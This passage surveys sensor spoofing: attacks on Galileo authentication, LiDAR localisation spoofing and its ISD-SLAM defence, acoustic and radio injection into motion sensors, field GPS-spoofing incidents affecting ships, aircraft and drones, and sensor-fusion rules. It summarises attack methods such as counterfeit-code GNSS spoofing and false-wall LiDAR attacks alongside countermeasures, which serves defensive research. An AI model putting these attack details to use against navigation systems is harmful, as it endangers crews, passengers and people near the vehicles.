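Adoption is at an early stage. Since December 2025, new trucks and buses registered in the EU have had to carry an OSNMA-capable tachograph, which records driving times. Manufacturers have also built OSNMA into timing receivers and chips for small devices. But *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (October 2025) noted that the vast majority of receivers did not support authentication. GPS messages do not yet carry authentication tags, though there are plans for Galileo to broadcast authentication data for them.

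A Finnish study found that strong jamming can overcome and degrade OSNMA, which authenticates Galileo's navigation messages, according to a summary by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026). A receiver then has to choose between having no position and using one it cannot verify.

### Why a genuine message can give a false position

A receiver calculates its position from the navigation message and the signal's travel time, but OSNMA protects only the message. A rebroadcast signal passes the check because its message and tag are genuine, even though it arrives from the wrong place. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) describes a more flexible attack that puts the authentic message on a counterfeit code with different timing. This lets the attacker choose the false position, while simple rebroadcasting, called meaconing, can only give the position of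 the attacker's antenna.

*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a replay was fast enough to pass an OSNMA receiver's time check. The European GNSS Service Centre says that OSNMA reduces the effects of spoofing by identifying data that fail authentication, but does not prevent spoofing.

Rebroadcasting a signal can normally only delay it, just as relaying a LiDAR pulse can only make a ghost appear further away than the spoofer. Some attackers could try to get round this limit by guessing each part of the message before it has fully arrived. OSNMA makes guessing riskier because wrong guesses corrupt the authenticated data and can cause the authentication check to fail.

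Galileo's next service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), is meant to protect the travel time as well. It uses an encrypted code that an attacker cannot generate in advance. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports a two-hour test on 16 September 2026, in which five satellites broadcast the signal and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it. The Norwegian receivers were at Jammertest, an annual event where the authorities jam and spoof satellite navigation. *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (2026) describes using authenticated distances to calculate a receiver's clock error. ESA expects validation in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

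SAS should stop attackers from transmitting a genuine message on a code they generated themselves. A plain rebroadcast is harder to detect because it copies the encrypted code too. The receiver could notice that all the signals are late, but only if its clock is accurate enough. An extra path of 300 metres delays a signal by one microsecond, and a clock that is off by one part in a million drifts by that much every second. ESA says that SAS and OSNMA together will let receivers reject "a wide range" of spoofing attacks.

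### Finding a position by matching scans

Self-driving cars need a more precise position than ordinary GNSS provides, so many compare each LiDAR scan with a stored map, or with earlier scans, and look for the position where the two fit best. The software pairs each point in the scan with a nearby point on the map, then moves and rotates the whole scan to minimize the distances between paired points. It repeats this until the result stops changing.

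False points shift the position that best fits the data. Suppose 1,000 real points fit one position and 500 false points fit another, one metre to the left. If the software minimises the sum of the squared distances, it places the car a third of a metre to the left of its true position. According to earlier figures cited in *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025), a car can touch the lane line after an error of 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway.

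Real matching software is more robust than this example. It ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, and it still works well when a lorry hides part of the view. It is weaker in places with few useful shapes. A long, straight wall fixes the car's distance from the wall but provides almost no information about how far along it the car is. If a single signpost provides that information, an attacker needs to falsify only the signpost.

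Nagata and colleagues measure this weakness with a matrix that describes how strongly the points hold the estimate in each direction. For each point, J_i records how its distance to the map changes when the estimated position or angle changes slightly, and the matrix is

H = Σ J_iᵀJ_i.

The smallest eigenvalue of H corresponds to the direction that the scan constrains least. If this eigenvalue is close to zero, a small change in the points can move the estimate a long way. The researchers then looked for places where the points that matter most in this direction are close enough together for one spoofer to reach them all. Open areas scored much worse than streets lined with buildings.

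### Errors of several metres

In their field test, Nagata and colleagues drove a small robot with a VLP-32c LiDAR past a spoofer up to 50 metres away. They tried removing points and adding a false wall, and processed the data with three common localisation programs.

| Localisation program | Error after removing points | Error after adding points |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
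| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

All six errors are far larger than the lane margins. They are differences between the paths estimated with and without the attack, not distances the robot physically strayed from its route. The researchers also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres to make some parts of the course more vulnerable, and assumed a victim that used neither motion sensors nor GNSS to find its position.

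In simulation, adding points had worked better than removing them. In the field test, removing points worked better, probably because the spoofer could falsify only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. The error in simulation also depended strongly on location. In most settings with a low vulnerability score, the average error stayed below half a metre. But for KISS-ICP, a false wall caused an average error of 7.7 metres in a range of scores that the paper describes as fairly safe.

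In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to places with many buildings or other distinctive shapes. Their earlier false wall was curved, so its points pulled the estimate in different directions and partly cancelled each other out. The new version uses flat or L-shaped walls, which pull mostly in one direction. The wall also moves towards and away from the LiDAR, so that small errors add up from scan to scan. If it moves too far between scans, the matching software rejects its points, and the attack becomes much less effective.

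In simulations on recordings from a university campus, the new attack produced an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the old wall. Two of the three programs tested, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine LiDAR and motion sensor data into one estimate, but this alone did not protect them.

The attack's success rate was nearly 100% in real indoor tests. This is weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks would be, because the researchers ran the software 100 times on each recording with different random starting values. The target was a VLP-16, an old LiDAR that lets attackers place points almost freely. Nagata and colleagues expect timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting to limit the attack on newer models.

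Timing randomisation protects mainly against false walls. It does not stop the flood of pulses that removes real points, and removal caused the largest errors in the 2025 field test. Fingerprinting helps more against removal because an attacker usually has to affect a wide sector to disturb a scan match. In the removal tests by Sato and colleagues, widening the sector weakened the attack greatly on one fingerprinted LiDAR but only slightly on another.

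### Checking the map match against the wheels

*D-SLAMSpoof* also proposes a defence, ISD-SLAM, which compares the LiDAR position with dead reckoning from motion sensors and wheel rotation, which a laser cannot change. The software calculates a weighted sum of the differences in direction and speed between the two estimates. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR position and continues by dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts the matching and connects the new path to the old one.

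In simulations on two courses, the detector caught 97% of the spoofing errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The defence also prevented the sudden growth in position error. It used the same kind of motion data that FAST-LIO2 already had, but kept the data separate from the LiDAR estimate. The detector could compare the two only because the false points had not yet influenced both.

Nagata and colleagues did not test the defence against a real laser, and they say that choosing the weights is difficult on an unknown route. Dead reckoning also becomes less accurate over time. A one-degree heading error puts a car 1.7 metres to the side after 100 metres, which is more than twice the highway margin. The defence can work through a short attack, perhaps for long enough to stop safely, but it cannot replace the map for a whole journey. It also assumes that the motion sensors' readings are correct.

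### How sound turns into motion

A micro-machined accelerometer contains a tiny silicon mass on silicon springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind, and a circuit measures how far it moves. A micro-machined gyroscope keeps a mass vibrating. When the chip rotates, the mass also vibrates slightly sideways, and a circuit converts the size of that sideways motion into a rotation rate.

Like any mass on a spring, these parts have a natural frequency, which is √(k/m)/(2π) for a mass m and spring stiffness k. Sound at this frequency pushes the mass a little with each wave, and the movement grows large until friction balances it, an effect called resonance. The circuit measures the movement correctly but cannot detect that sound caused it.

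The resonant frequency is usually far above that of any movement a car or drone can make, so the resulting signal should be easy to remove, but two flaws in the electronics let it through. If the vibration is too strong for the amplifier, the amplifier may cut off one side of the wave more than the other, leaving a constant false reading. The second flaw, aliasing, arises when the chip samples the signal. Xiao and colleagues list both flaws in their survey of sensor hardware.

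Aliasing also makes a car's wheels seem to turn slowly backwards on film, when each wheel makes almost a full turn between frames. Similarly, if a chip samples a 20,001 Hz tone 1,000 times a second, each sample falls slightly later in the wave's cycle than the last, and the chip records a slow movement of 1 Hz. At exactly 20,000 Hz, every sample falls at the same point in the cycle, so the chip records a constant acceleration. In general, a tone of frequency f appears at |f − k·f_s|, where f_s is the sampling rate and k is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

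Even a small constant false reading matters, because the error keeps adding up in the calculated speed and position until another sensor corrects it.

### From crashing a drone to controlling a sensor

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 gyroscope models and found resonance in seven. They then played sound at two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, while the other kept flying. A drone's control loop constantly adjusts the rotors in response to measured rotation, so erratic readings make the drone tip itself over.

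The researchers mounted the speaker on the drone, which is not a realistic attack. They calculated that a painfully loud source, producing 140 decibels at one metre, could work from nearly 40 metres away, but they did not test it at that distance.

In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could add a false signal to the output of 15 models and control the output more fully on 13. They made a fitness tracker count steps that no one had taken, and used sound from a phone's own speaker to influence an app that steered a toy car.

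Keeping control for long was difficult because a chip's sampling rate is never perfectly steady. In the example above, a rise of 0.01%, to 1,000.1 samples a second, turns the constant reading at 20,000 Hz into a 2 Hz oscillation. Its positive and negative halves cancel, so the false speed disappears again.

*Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to use the oscillation. If the sound is louder during one half of each cycle, the two halves no longer cancel, and the false rotation or speed keeps growing. Shifting the timing of the sound wave has a similar effect. The researchers could influence 17 of the 25 devices they tested, which included phones and self-balancing scooters.

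Distance remains the main limit. Xiao and colleagues give 7.7 metres as the longest range shown for an acoustic attack on sensors other than microphones. The attacker must also know the sensor's resonant frequency and usually needs a bulky amplifier. A parked robot or a drone hovering nearby is therefore a much easier target than a drone flying past.

### Radio interference with motion sensors

Radio waves can induce false voltages in wires, as the attacks on LiDAR electronics showed. According to Xiao and colleagues, this rarely works on micro-machined sensors themselves. A wire picks up radio waves best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long, and the conductors inside these chips are only micrometres long, far too short to pick up ordinary radio waves efficiently.

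The connections outside the chip are longer than those inside it, and they can also be attacked. *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes using electromagnetic interference to disturb the digital link between a drone's motion sensor and its flight controller. The controller received corrupted data, and the drone lost control. The attack does not depend on the sensor's resonant frequency, so damping the sensor against sound would not help. It is closer to jamming than to the controlled false motion of Tu and colleagues, and error checks on the link could at least reveal that the data are damaged.

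Short range also limits these attacks. Xiao and colleagues found that many attacks by radiated interference, on all types of sensor, worked only within about 10 centimetres, and that the equipment was often expensive and large. Interference sent through a power cable can travel more than 10 metres, but it reaches only machines connected to that cable, so it could affect a robot arm in a factory but not a drone in flight.

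### Keeping false motion out

Foam or a closed housing can damp the sound before it reaches the sensor, though both take up space and may trap heat. The mounting also matters. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that a circuit board can have its own resonance, which disturbed vibration sensors placed at certain points on it. A chip that passes its tests alone may therefore fail once it is inside a machine.

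Filtering has to happen before sampling, because once a 20,000 Hz tone appears in the data as a slow movement, software cannot distinguish it from a real one by frequency. An analogue filter that removes everything above half the sampling rate prevents aliasing, provided the amplifier before it can handle the full vibration without cutting off the peaks of the wave.

Changing when samples are taken also helps. Trippel and colleagues proposed sampling at random times, so that the samples fall on different parts of the sound wave and mostly cancel when averaged. With 100 such samples, the typical remaining error is about 7% of the wave's height. Their other method takes pairs of samples half a resonance cycle apart. The false parts are then equal and opposite, while the real motion barely changes in between, so the average keeps only the real motion. Both methods require control over when the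 chip samples, which a machine's manufacturer may not have if the sensor comes with its own digital converter.

These remedies are easier to apply if designers know about the weakness. Standard tests focus on accuracy within the sensor's normal range, and Xiao and colleagues point out that data sheets do not mention vulnerabilities outside it. A buyer comparing two gyroscopes may therefore have to test them with sound to learn which one resists it.

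As with a camera's stabiliser, a second motion sensor is a useful check only if it reacts differently to the sound. Two identical gyroscopes on the same board have nearly the same natural frequency, so one tone may disturb both, just as the same counterfeit signals deceived both of the yacht's GPS antennas. Wheel sensors, or a camera that follows the ground, measure motion differently. For example, a sound that shakes a gyroscope does not turn the wheels.

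## Ships, aircraft and drones given false positions in the field

Satellite spoofing is the only form of sensor spoofing with a large record outside the laboratory. Militaries do most such spoofing, usually to stop drones and guided weapons, but civilian ships and aircraft nearby receive the same false signals.

Much of this record exists because ships and aircraft broadcast their own positions, ships through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and aircraft through a similar system called ADS-B. Both systems normally take the position from the vehicle's satellite receiver, so if a transmitter spoofs the receiver, anyone picking up the broadcasts can see the reported position jump to the wrong place.

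A jump in a broadcast position is good evidence that the position was false, but weaker evidence of the cause. A jammed receiver can also produce erratic positions before it loses the signal completely. An attacker can also forge the broadcast without affecting any receiver. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while the ship was in port at Odesa. Analysts concluded that someone had fabricated the messages.

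### Iran and the RQ-170

On 4 December 2011, Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. A few days later it showed a largely intact aircraft on television. US officials acknowledged losing a drone but blamed a malfunction.

The spoofing claim comes mainly from an interview with an unnamed Iranian engineer, which The Christian Science Monitor published that month. He said Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's radio link, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sent it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. He said the drone's underside was damaged because the landing site and the base differed in altitude by a few metres.

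Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which are much harder to fake, but this doesn't rule out spoofing. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) describes a state that jams the encrypted signals so that receivers fall back on the open ones, which it then spoofs. That does not show that Iran could do this in 2011, or that the RQ-170 would have fallen back on the open signals.

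The landing is harder to explain. The Texas group spoofed a small helicopter drone six months later and found that crashing a drone was easy but steering one along a chosen path was difficult. Iran's capture of the aircraft is well established, but its account of the method remains unverified.

### Ships in the Black Sea

In June 2017, the master of a ship near the Russian port of Novorossiysk reported that the ship's GPS showed it at Gelendzhik airport, more than 30 kilometres away. AIS ship-tracking data showed at least 20 other ships at the same airport. In a 2019 report, the research organisation C4ADS counted 9,883 suspected spoofing incidents in Russia, Crimea and Syria since February 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian ships.

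In August 2024, Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea that, according to OPSGROUP, Russian forces had been using for GPS spoofing. Data from two companies that monitor interference showed a significant drop in spoofing in the area afterwards, which is evidence that the rig was one source. OPSGROUP says the Russian forces were targeting ships, but aircraft received the same signals.

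### Groundings and collisions

Showing that interference caused an accident is much harder. On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Analysts at Windward, a maritime data company, blamed GPS interference because the ship's AIS position had been jumping. The jumps are evidence of interference, but they do not show that the crew was steering by the false position when the ship ran aground.

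The cause of a collision on 17 June 2025 is also disputed. The tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire off the United Arab Emirates, near the Strait of Hormuz, during heavy interference. Two days earlier, AIS had shown Front Eagle on land in Iran. However, the Emirati energy ministry attributed the collision to one ship's navigational misjudgement.

Interference can contribute to a collision even if a ship's own crew notices it, because other crews may see the ship in the wrong place on their AIS displays. Crews can check those positions against radar and what their lookouts see. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, interference of uncertain origin again made many ships near the Strait of Hormuz appear to be on land.

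### Long Beach, January 2026

Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages by radio. Aircraft and ground stations also recorded problems. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes AIS tracks in which a large container ship appeared to travel at more than 100 knots and a tanker at more than 30. Another ship's AIS transmissions stopped for nearly an hour.

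The disruption covered more than 100 miles, including the shipping lanes into Los Angeles and Long Beach. It lasted about an hour, although the largest position jumps took only a few minutes. Visibility was good, and all the affected ships reached port safely.

The US Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward consider a scheduled military test, centred on the Point Mugu Sea Range, the most likely source, but say the data don't prove it. They describe the jumps as consistent with spoofing or another kind of disruption. Jamming is also plausible, particularly since the ground stations recorded abnormal signal-to-noise ratios. The event is so far weak evidence of a spoofing attack, but it shows that interference can affect a busy port far from a war.

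### Drones diverted in Ukraine

Spoofing a drone can make it miss its target even if the spoofer cannot control where it goes. In a 2023 essay, Ukraine's then commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, described a nationwide system called Pokrova that could replace satellite navigation signals with false ones. OPSGROUP recorded a new spoofing area in western Ukraine in August 2024.

Published figures do not show how many drones spoofing systems have diverted. On 26 November 2024, Ukraine's air force said that Russia had launched 188 drones overnight. It said it had shot down 76 and lost track of 95, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five had headed towards Belarus. Electronic warfare includes jamming as well as spoofing, and Russia also launches cheap decoys that may run out of fuel.

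Interference can also serve as an excuse for an incursion. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Belarus said electronic warfare had sent drones off course. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. A drone's flight path alone may not settle such a dispute, since a diverted drone and one sent on purpose can follow the same route.

### Where the airline figures come from

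Airline crews began reporting widespread spoofing in September 2023, first around Baghdad and then in the eastern Mediterranean. News reports now often repeat two figures, 36,253 interference events and 41,000 spoofed flights in a month. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* attributes both to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The figures come from documents on an ICAO website, but other organisations produced those documents.

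The first figure comes from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. Faqir (2025) presented it in *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* at an ICAO meeting in Doha. The figure counts incidents that participating airlines reported, and most of those incidents were jamming.

The second number comes from OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in international flight operations. The company SkAI Data Services and Zurich University of Applied Sciences calculated it by looking for false positions in ADS-B broadcasts. OPSGROUP's workgroup had 950 participants, including pilots, air traffic controllers and manufacturers.

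| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,253 | Reported interference incidents | January 2023 to September 2024 | Faqir |
| 25,756 | Of these, incidents reported as jamming | Same period | Faqir |
| 10,497 | Of these, incidents reported as spoofing | Same period | Faqir |
| 998,073 | GPS signal losses recorded by aircraft | Same period | Faqir |
| 41,000 | Flights estimated to have been spoofed | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | OPSGROUP |

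Spoofing reports average 500 a month, compared with 41,000 affected flights in the one month OPSGROUP examined. Spoofing was rising sharply at the time, but the gap is probably mainly because many crews and airlines do not report every encounter. OPSGROUP quotes crews who stopped reporting spoofing because it had become routine.

OPSGROUP notes that the ADS-B estimate misses some spoofing, and that only 17,000 of the 41,000 flights could be assigned to a region. It gives an average of about 1,500 spoofed flights a day by August 2024, but its monthly total works out at about 1,280 a day. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Electronic Warfare* (2024) cites more than 1,100 a day in August, from the same data providers. OPSGROUP also calls the rise from 300 to 1,500 flights a day a 500% increase, but the correct figure is 400%.

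For more recent years, the best figures in these sources are for signal loss, which mainly measures jamming. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 39.9 losses per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These rates are lower than the 79.85 that Faqir gives for January 2023 to September 2024, so IATA may have changed the sample or the definition. The small rise in 2025 does not show that spoofing also levelled off. In July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported that jamming and spoofing had become more intense and sophisticated.

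### What happened on the spoofed flights

OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft with spoofing, but some aircraft that were accidentally exposed turned off course without their crews noticing. In September 2023, one almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base. Several crews reported nearly landing on the wrong parallel runway after their map display shifted.

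One air traffic control centre received 2,021 reports of interference between January and July 2024 and classified 595 of them as spoofing. In 382 cases, a controller had to direct the aircraft because it could not navigate by itself.

The effects of spoofing can also return after the aircraft leaves the spoofed area. A receiver stores orbital data for each satellite, along with a time that determines when to replace it. If a spoofer sends false orbital data dated several hours ahead, the receiver may keep that data even after its position looks normal again. As the satellites with false data rise above the horizon, the receiver combines their genuine signals with the wrong orbits, and the position it calculates becomes unreliable.

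OPSGROUP thinks this may explain the erratic track of a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The flight encountered spoofing early on and had trouble for the rest of the journey.

The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that a Boeing 787 aborted two landings in July 2024, one of them 50 feet above the ground, after a loss of GPS caused several instrument problems. The loss of GPS alone does not show that the aircraft was spoofed.

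### The New Mexico crash

On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed into a mountainside near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing all four people on board. Military jamming had disrupted the aircraft's GPS, according to federal investigators cited in Funk's *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The incident involved jamming rather than spoofing. The disruption is better established than its role in the crash, and the Interior Department's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says only that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation.

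According to the Associated Press, a controller persuaded the military to stop jamming, but let the jamming resume after the pilots said they could see the airport and would land visually. The aircraft crashed shortly afterwards. The report quotes the objection that pilots who can see a runway should be able to see a mountain, but at night an unlit mountain is much harder to see than a lit runway.

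The pilots had received a warning about the interference. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, Ruidoso's automated weather broadcast was also out of service, which ruled out both the GPS approach and the main radio-guided one. The crew might therefore have needed to land visually even without jamming.

The jamming at White Sands Missile Range, where the Texas group tested its spoofer in 2012, may have been meant to protect aircraft from spoofing. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) cites the group's leader, Todd Humphreys, who says that some tests there use false GPS signals. The Army placed powerful jammers around the range to drown out these signals before they could mislead civilian aircraft, but jamming also deprives crews of GPS.

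### How terrain warnings work

A terrain-warning system uses rules to detect when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground and tells the pilots to climb. Its basic version uses a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below. The system combines this height with how fast it is changing and other information, such as whether the wheels are down. Satellite spoofing does not affect this version, but it gives little warning of a steep mountain ahead.

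The enhanced version looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's estimated position and altitude with a stored terrain map. For level flight, a simplified version of the rule is to warn the crew if

h(p + vt) + m > z

for any time t within the next minute or so. Here p is the aircraft's estimated horizontal position, v its velocity and z its altitude, h is the height of the terrain on the map, and m is a safety margin.

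When an airliner is cruising, a false altitude matters more than a false horizontal position. At 11,000 metres, the aircraft is more than 2,000 metres higher than Mount Everest, so a false horizontal position cannot put a mountain in its way. But if the false altitude is 100 metres and the terrain below is 900 metres high, the aircraft appears to be underground. According to OPSGROUP, the enhanced ground proximity warning system can use other sensors for horizontal position but relies on GPS for altitude.

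Spoofing can also prevent a necessary warning. If an aircraft at 2,000 metres is flying towards a 2,300-metre ridge but its false altitude is 4,000 metres, the look-ahead rule detects no danger. It also detects none if a false horizontal position puts the aircraft over the sea. IATA lists both missing and false warnings among the possible effects of interference, but the documented incidents mostly involve false alarms.

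### False "pull up" alarms

Between January 2023 and September 2024, airlines reported 8,896 terrain warnings linked to interference, according to Faqir. Aircraft recorders separately logged 15,023 terrain warnings during cruise, or 1.2 per 1,000 flights. Spoofing may not have caused all of these, but a terrain warning at cruising altitude is very unlikely to be genuine.

The false warnings can continue long after the spoofing ends. OPSGROUP says the terrain computer may keep a false position or altitude even after the GPS receiver recovers, which explains why some alarms occur only near the destination. By then the aircraft is low enough that a warning could be genuine.

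Pilots learn to respond to a "pull up" warning with an immediate steep climb, which can be dangerous when the warning is false. The climb can bring the aircraft close to traffic above, and terrain warnings take priority over collision warnings in the cockpit. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) describes cases in which crews climbed rapidly without first coordinating with controllers. In seven months, the control centre that OPSGROUP studied recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight uncoordinated climbs due to spoofing.

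A steep climb can also make an aircraft stall at cruising altitude, where it has little spare speed and thrust. Some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed quickly fell into the danger range. Passengers and cabin crew may be out of their seats when this happens.

### What crews were told to do

According to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) slides, pilots must either ignore the alerts or carry out the required checklists and evasive manoeuvres. They cannot mute the spoken warnings or turn them down.

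OPSGROUP advises crews to switch off the look-ahead function at cruising altitude if their airline's procedures allow this. On approach, crews should expect false look-ahead alarms but immediately obey every warning from the basic system, which depends on the radio altimeter rather than GPS. They should discuss the difference before the flight, since they will have little time to work it out when an alarm sounds.

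Disconnecting GPS from the navigation computer does not protect the terrain-warning system, as many pilots believed it did, because the false data still reach that system by another route. Some crews reset the terrain computer using its circuit breaker after leaving the spoofed area. Operators that did this told OPSGROUP they had no further false warnings on those flights, but the evidence is anecdotal, and on some aircraft pilots cannot reach the breaker in flight.

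OPSGROUP also recommended changing the standard response to give pilots a short time, perhaps five seconds, to judge a warning before they climb. This would prevent some unnecessary manoeuvres, but would also use up part of the warning time when the danger is real. An aircraft at 250 knots travels about 640 metres in five seconds.

In its July 2026 bulletin, EASA tells airlines to train crews for satellite navigation interference, follow the manufacturer's instructions and check positions without using satellites. The bulletin also provides standard phrases for reporting jamming and spoofing to controllers. EASA did not consider the problem an "unsafe condition" that would justify a mandatory directive, but it left open the possibility of issuing one later. In the United States, the FAA updated its guide in March 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After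 First Release*, the new version lists false terrain warnings among the signs of interference.

### How pilots learn to ignore an alarm

False alarms make pilots less likely to trust a warning system, even after the equipment has recovered. In 2022, IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, warned that a pilot who receives a false alarm might disregard a real one later. OPSGROUP reported in *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024) that crews were getting "used to ignoring EGPWS [enhanced terrain-warning system] warnings, that we once ALWAYS followed".

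Ignoring terrain warnings in spoofed areas is a dangerous habit partly because it is usually correct. Suppose that, on routes through a spoofed area, one flight in 100 receives a false terrain warning and one in 100,000 receives a genuine one. Only about one warning in 1,000 is then genuine. A pilot who ignores them all will be right about 99.9% of the time, but may hit a mountain when a warning is genuine.

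A terrain warning is almost certainly false at 11,000 metres but may be real at 1,000 metres near mountains. Switching off the look-ahead function only in cruise therefore removes many false alarms with little added risk. But pilots have to remember to switch it back on, and if the computer has kept a false altitude, it may still give false warnings on approach.

OPSGROUP's evidence for the loss of trust comes mainly from crew reports and discussions, not from measured reaction times. In its survey of 1,997 flight crew, about 70% rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme. People worried about spoofing may have been more likely to answer, so the percentage may not apply to pilots in general. The FAA's guide, reproduced in part in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), also lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses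 to alerts among the possible effects.

OPSGROUP fears that the trend could undo decades of progress in preventing crashes into terrain, but it does not identify a crash in which a crew ignored a genuine warning because of earlier spoofing. Crashes into terrain are now so rare that even a large increase in risk might take years to show in accident statistics.

### Drone geofences

A geofence is a rule meant to keep a drone out of listed zones, such as the area around an airport. The drone compares its position from satellite navigation with the zone boundaries. Depending on the model and the zone, it may refuse to take off, stop at the boundary, land or only warn its operator.

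A false position can activate a drone's geofence when it shouldn't, or keep it from activating when it should. The geofence may make a drone over a park land if its receiver places it at an airport, but it won't activate for a drone at an airport if the receiver places it in a park.

At the DEF CON security conference in 2015, researchers from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 showed how a DJI Phantom 3 responded to false positions. The drone was in a no-fly zone in Beijing, but it took off when they gave it a false position in Hawaii. When they gave a flying drone a false position inside a no-fly zone, it landed automatically. The demonstration used one early consumer model, so it does not show how newer drones would respond.

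The evidence that spoofing is used outside the laboratory to trigger drones' geofences is mostly indirect. In 2016, phones near the Kremlin showed their location as Vnukovo airport, about 30 kilometres away. A common explanation is that the authorities wanted to ground consumer drones by giving them positions inside an airport's no-fly zone. The ships near Novorossiysk also appeared at an airport, and OPSGROUP found that false aircraft positions in 2024 were often at the airports of Beirut, Amman or Simferopol.

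The repeated use of airports fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a false position at a distant airport would also confuse a drone without a geofence. OPSGROUP says that police and security agencies at public events jam or spoof GPS to force drones to land, but it does not say whether they rely on geofences.

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced no-fly zones in 2013 and extended them across central Washington after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015. It later replaced many of its no-fly zones with warnings that the operator can dismiss, first in several European countries in 2024 and then in the United States in January 2025. DJI said the change brought its maps into line with official ones and left the decision to the operator, who is legally responsible for the flight. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, objected that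 automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety.

DJI's change alters what a spoofer can achieve, although the company did not present it as a response to spoofing. In zones that now produce only a warning, the geofence no longer grounds a drone that is given a false position at an airport. The operator can see that there is no airport nearby and continue flying. However, an operator who has dismissed several false warnings may also dismiss a genuine one. A drone whose false position is outside every zone still gives no warning.

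## Whether a false reading survives sensor fusion and consistency checks

The argument about rule checkers applies only if false readings reach the state estimate. Sensor fusion can prevent this, because a car with a camera, a LiDAR and a satellite receiver still has true readings from the other two when an attacker spoofs one sensor. Whether it does depends on how the software handles the disagreement and whether the attacker has accounted for the other sensors.

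### Three ways to combine detections

Suppose a car has a camera and a LiDAR that can each report an obstacle ahead. The software can accept the obstacle if either sensor reports it, or only if both do. It can also accept the obstacle if the weighted sum of the sensors' confidence scores reaches a threshold. In the table, the LiDAR's score counts for 60% and the camera's for 40%, and the threshold is 0.5. A sensor scores 0.9 for an obstacle it reports and 0 otherwise.

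| Rule | Ghost in LiDAR only | Ghost in camera only | Real object erased from LiDAR only | Real object erased from camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor | Car reacts to ghost | Car reacts to ghost | Object stays | Object stays |
| All sensors | No ghost | No ghost | Object disappears | Object disappears |
| Weighted | Car reacts to ghost | No ghost | Object disappears | Object stays |

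When two sensors disagree, the system cannot tell from their readings alone which one is false. The "any" rule accepts every ghost, and the "all" rule loses every object that an attacker erases from one sensor. The weighted rule here gives the same result as the LiDAR alone, because a LiDAR detection by itself scores 0.54 and a camera detection by itself scores 0.36. With a threshold of 0.3 it would work like the "any" rule, and with 0.6 like the "all" rule. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but an attacker who falsifies two of the three can still win it.

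Earlier tests included systems that used each of the two simple rules. The Tesla that slowed for a projected pedestrian acted on its camera alone, while Autoware's fusion required the camera and LiDAR to agree.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, call this late fusion, because each sensor's software detects objects before the system combines the results. To match the detections, the software projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the camera image and checks whether the two boxes overlap enough. In early fusion, a neural network receives raw or lightly processed data from both sensors and learns during training how to combine them. No one writes down a rule for combining the data, so researchers have to test the network to find out which sensor it relies on.

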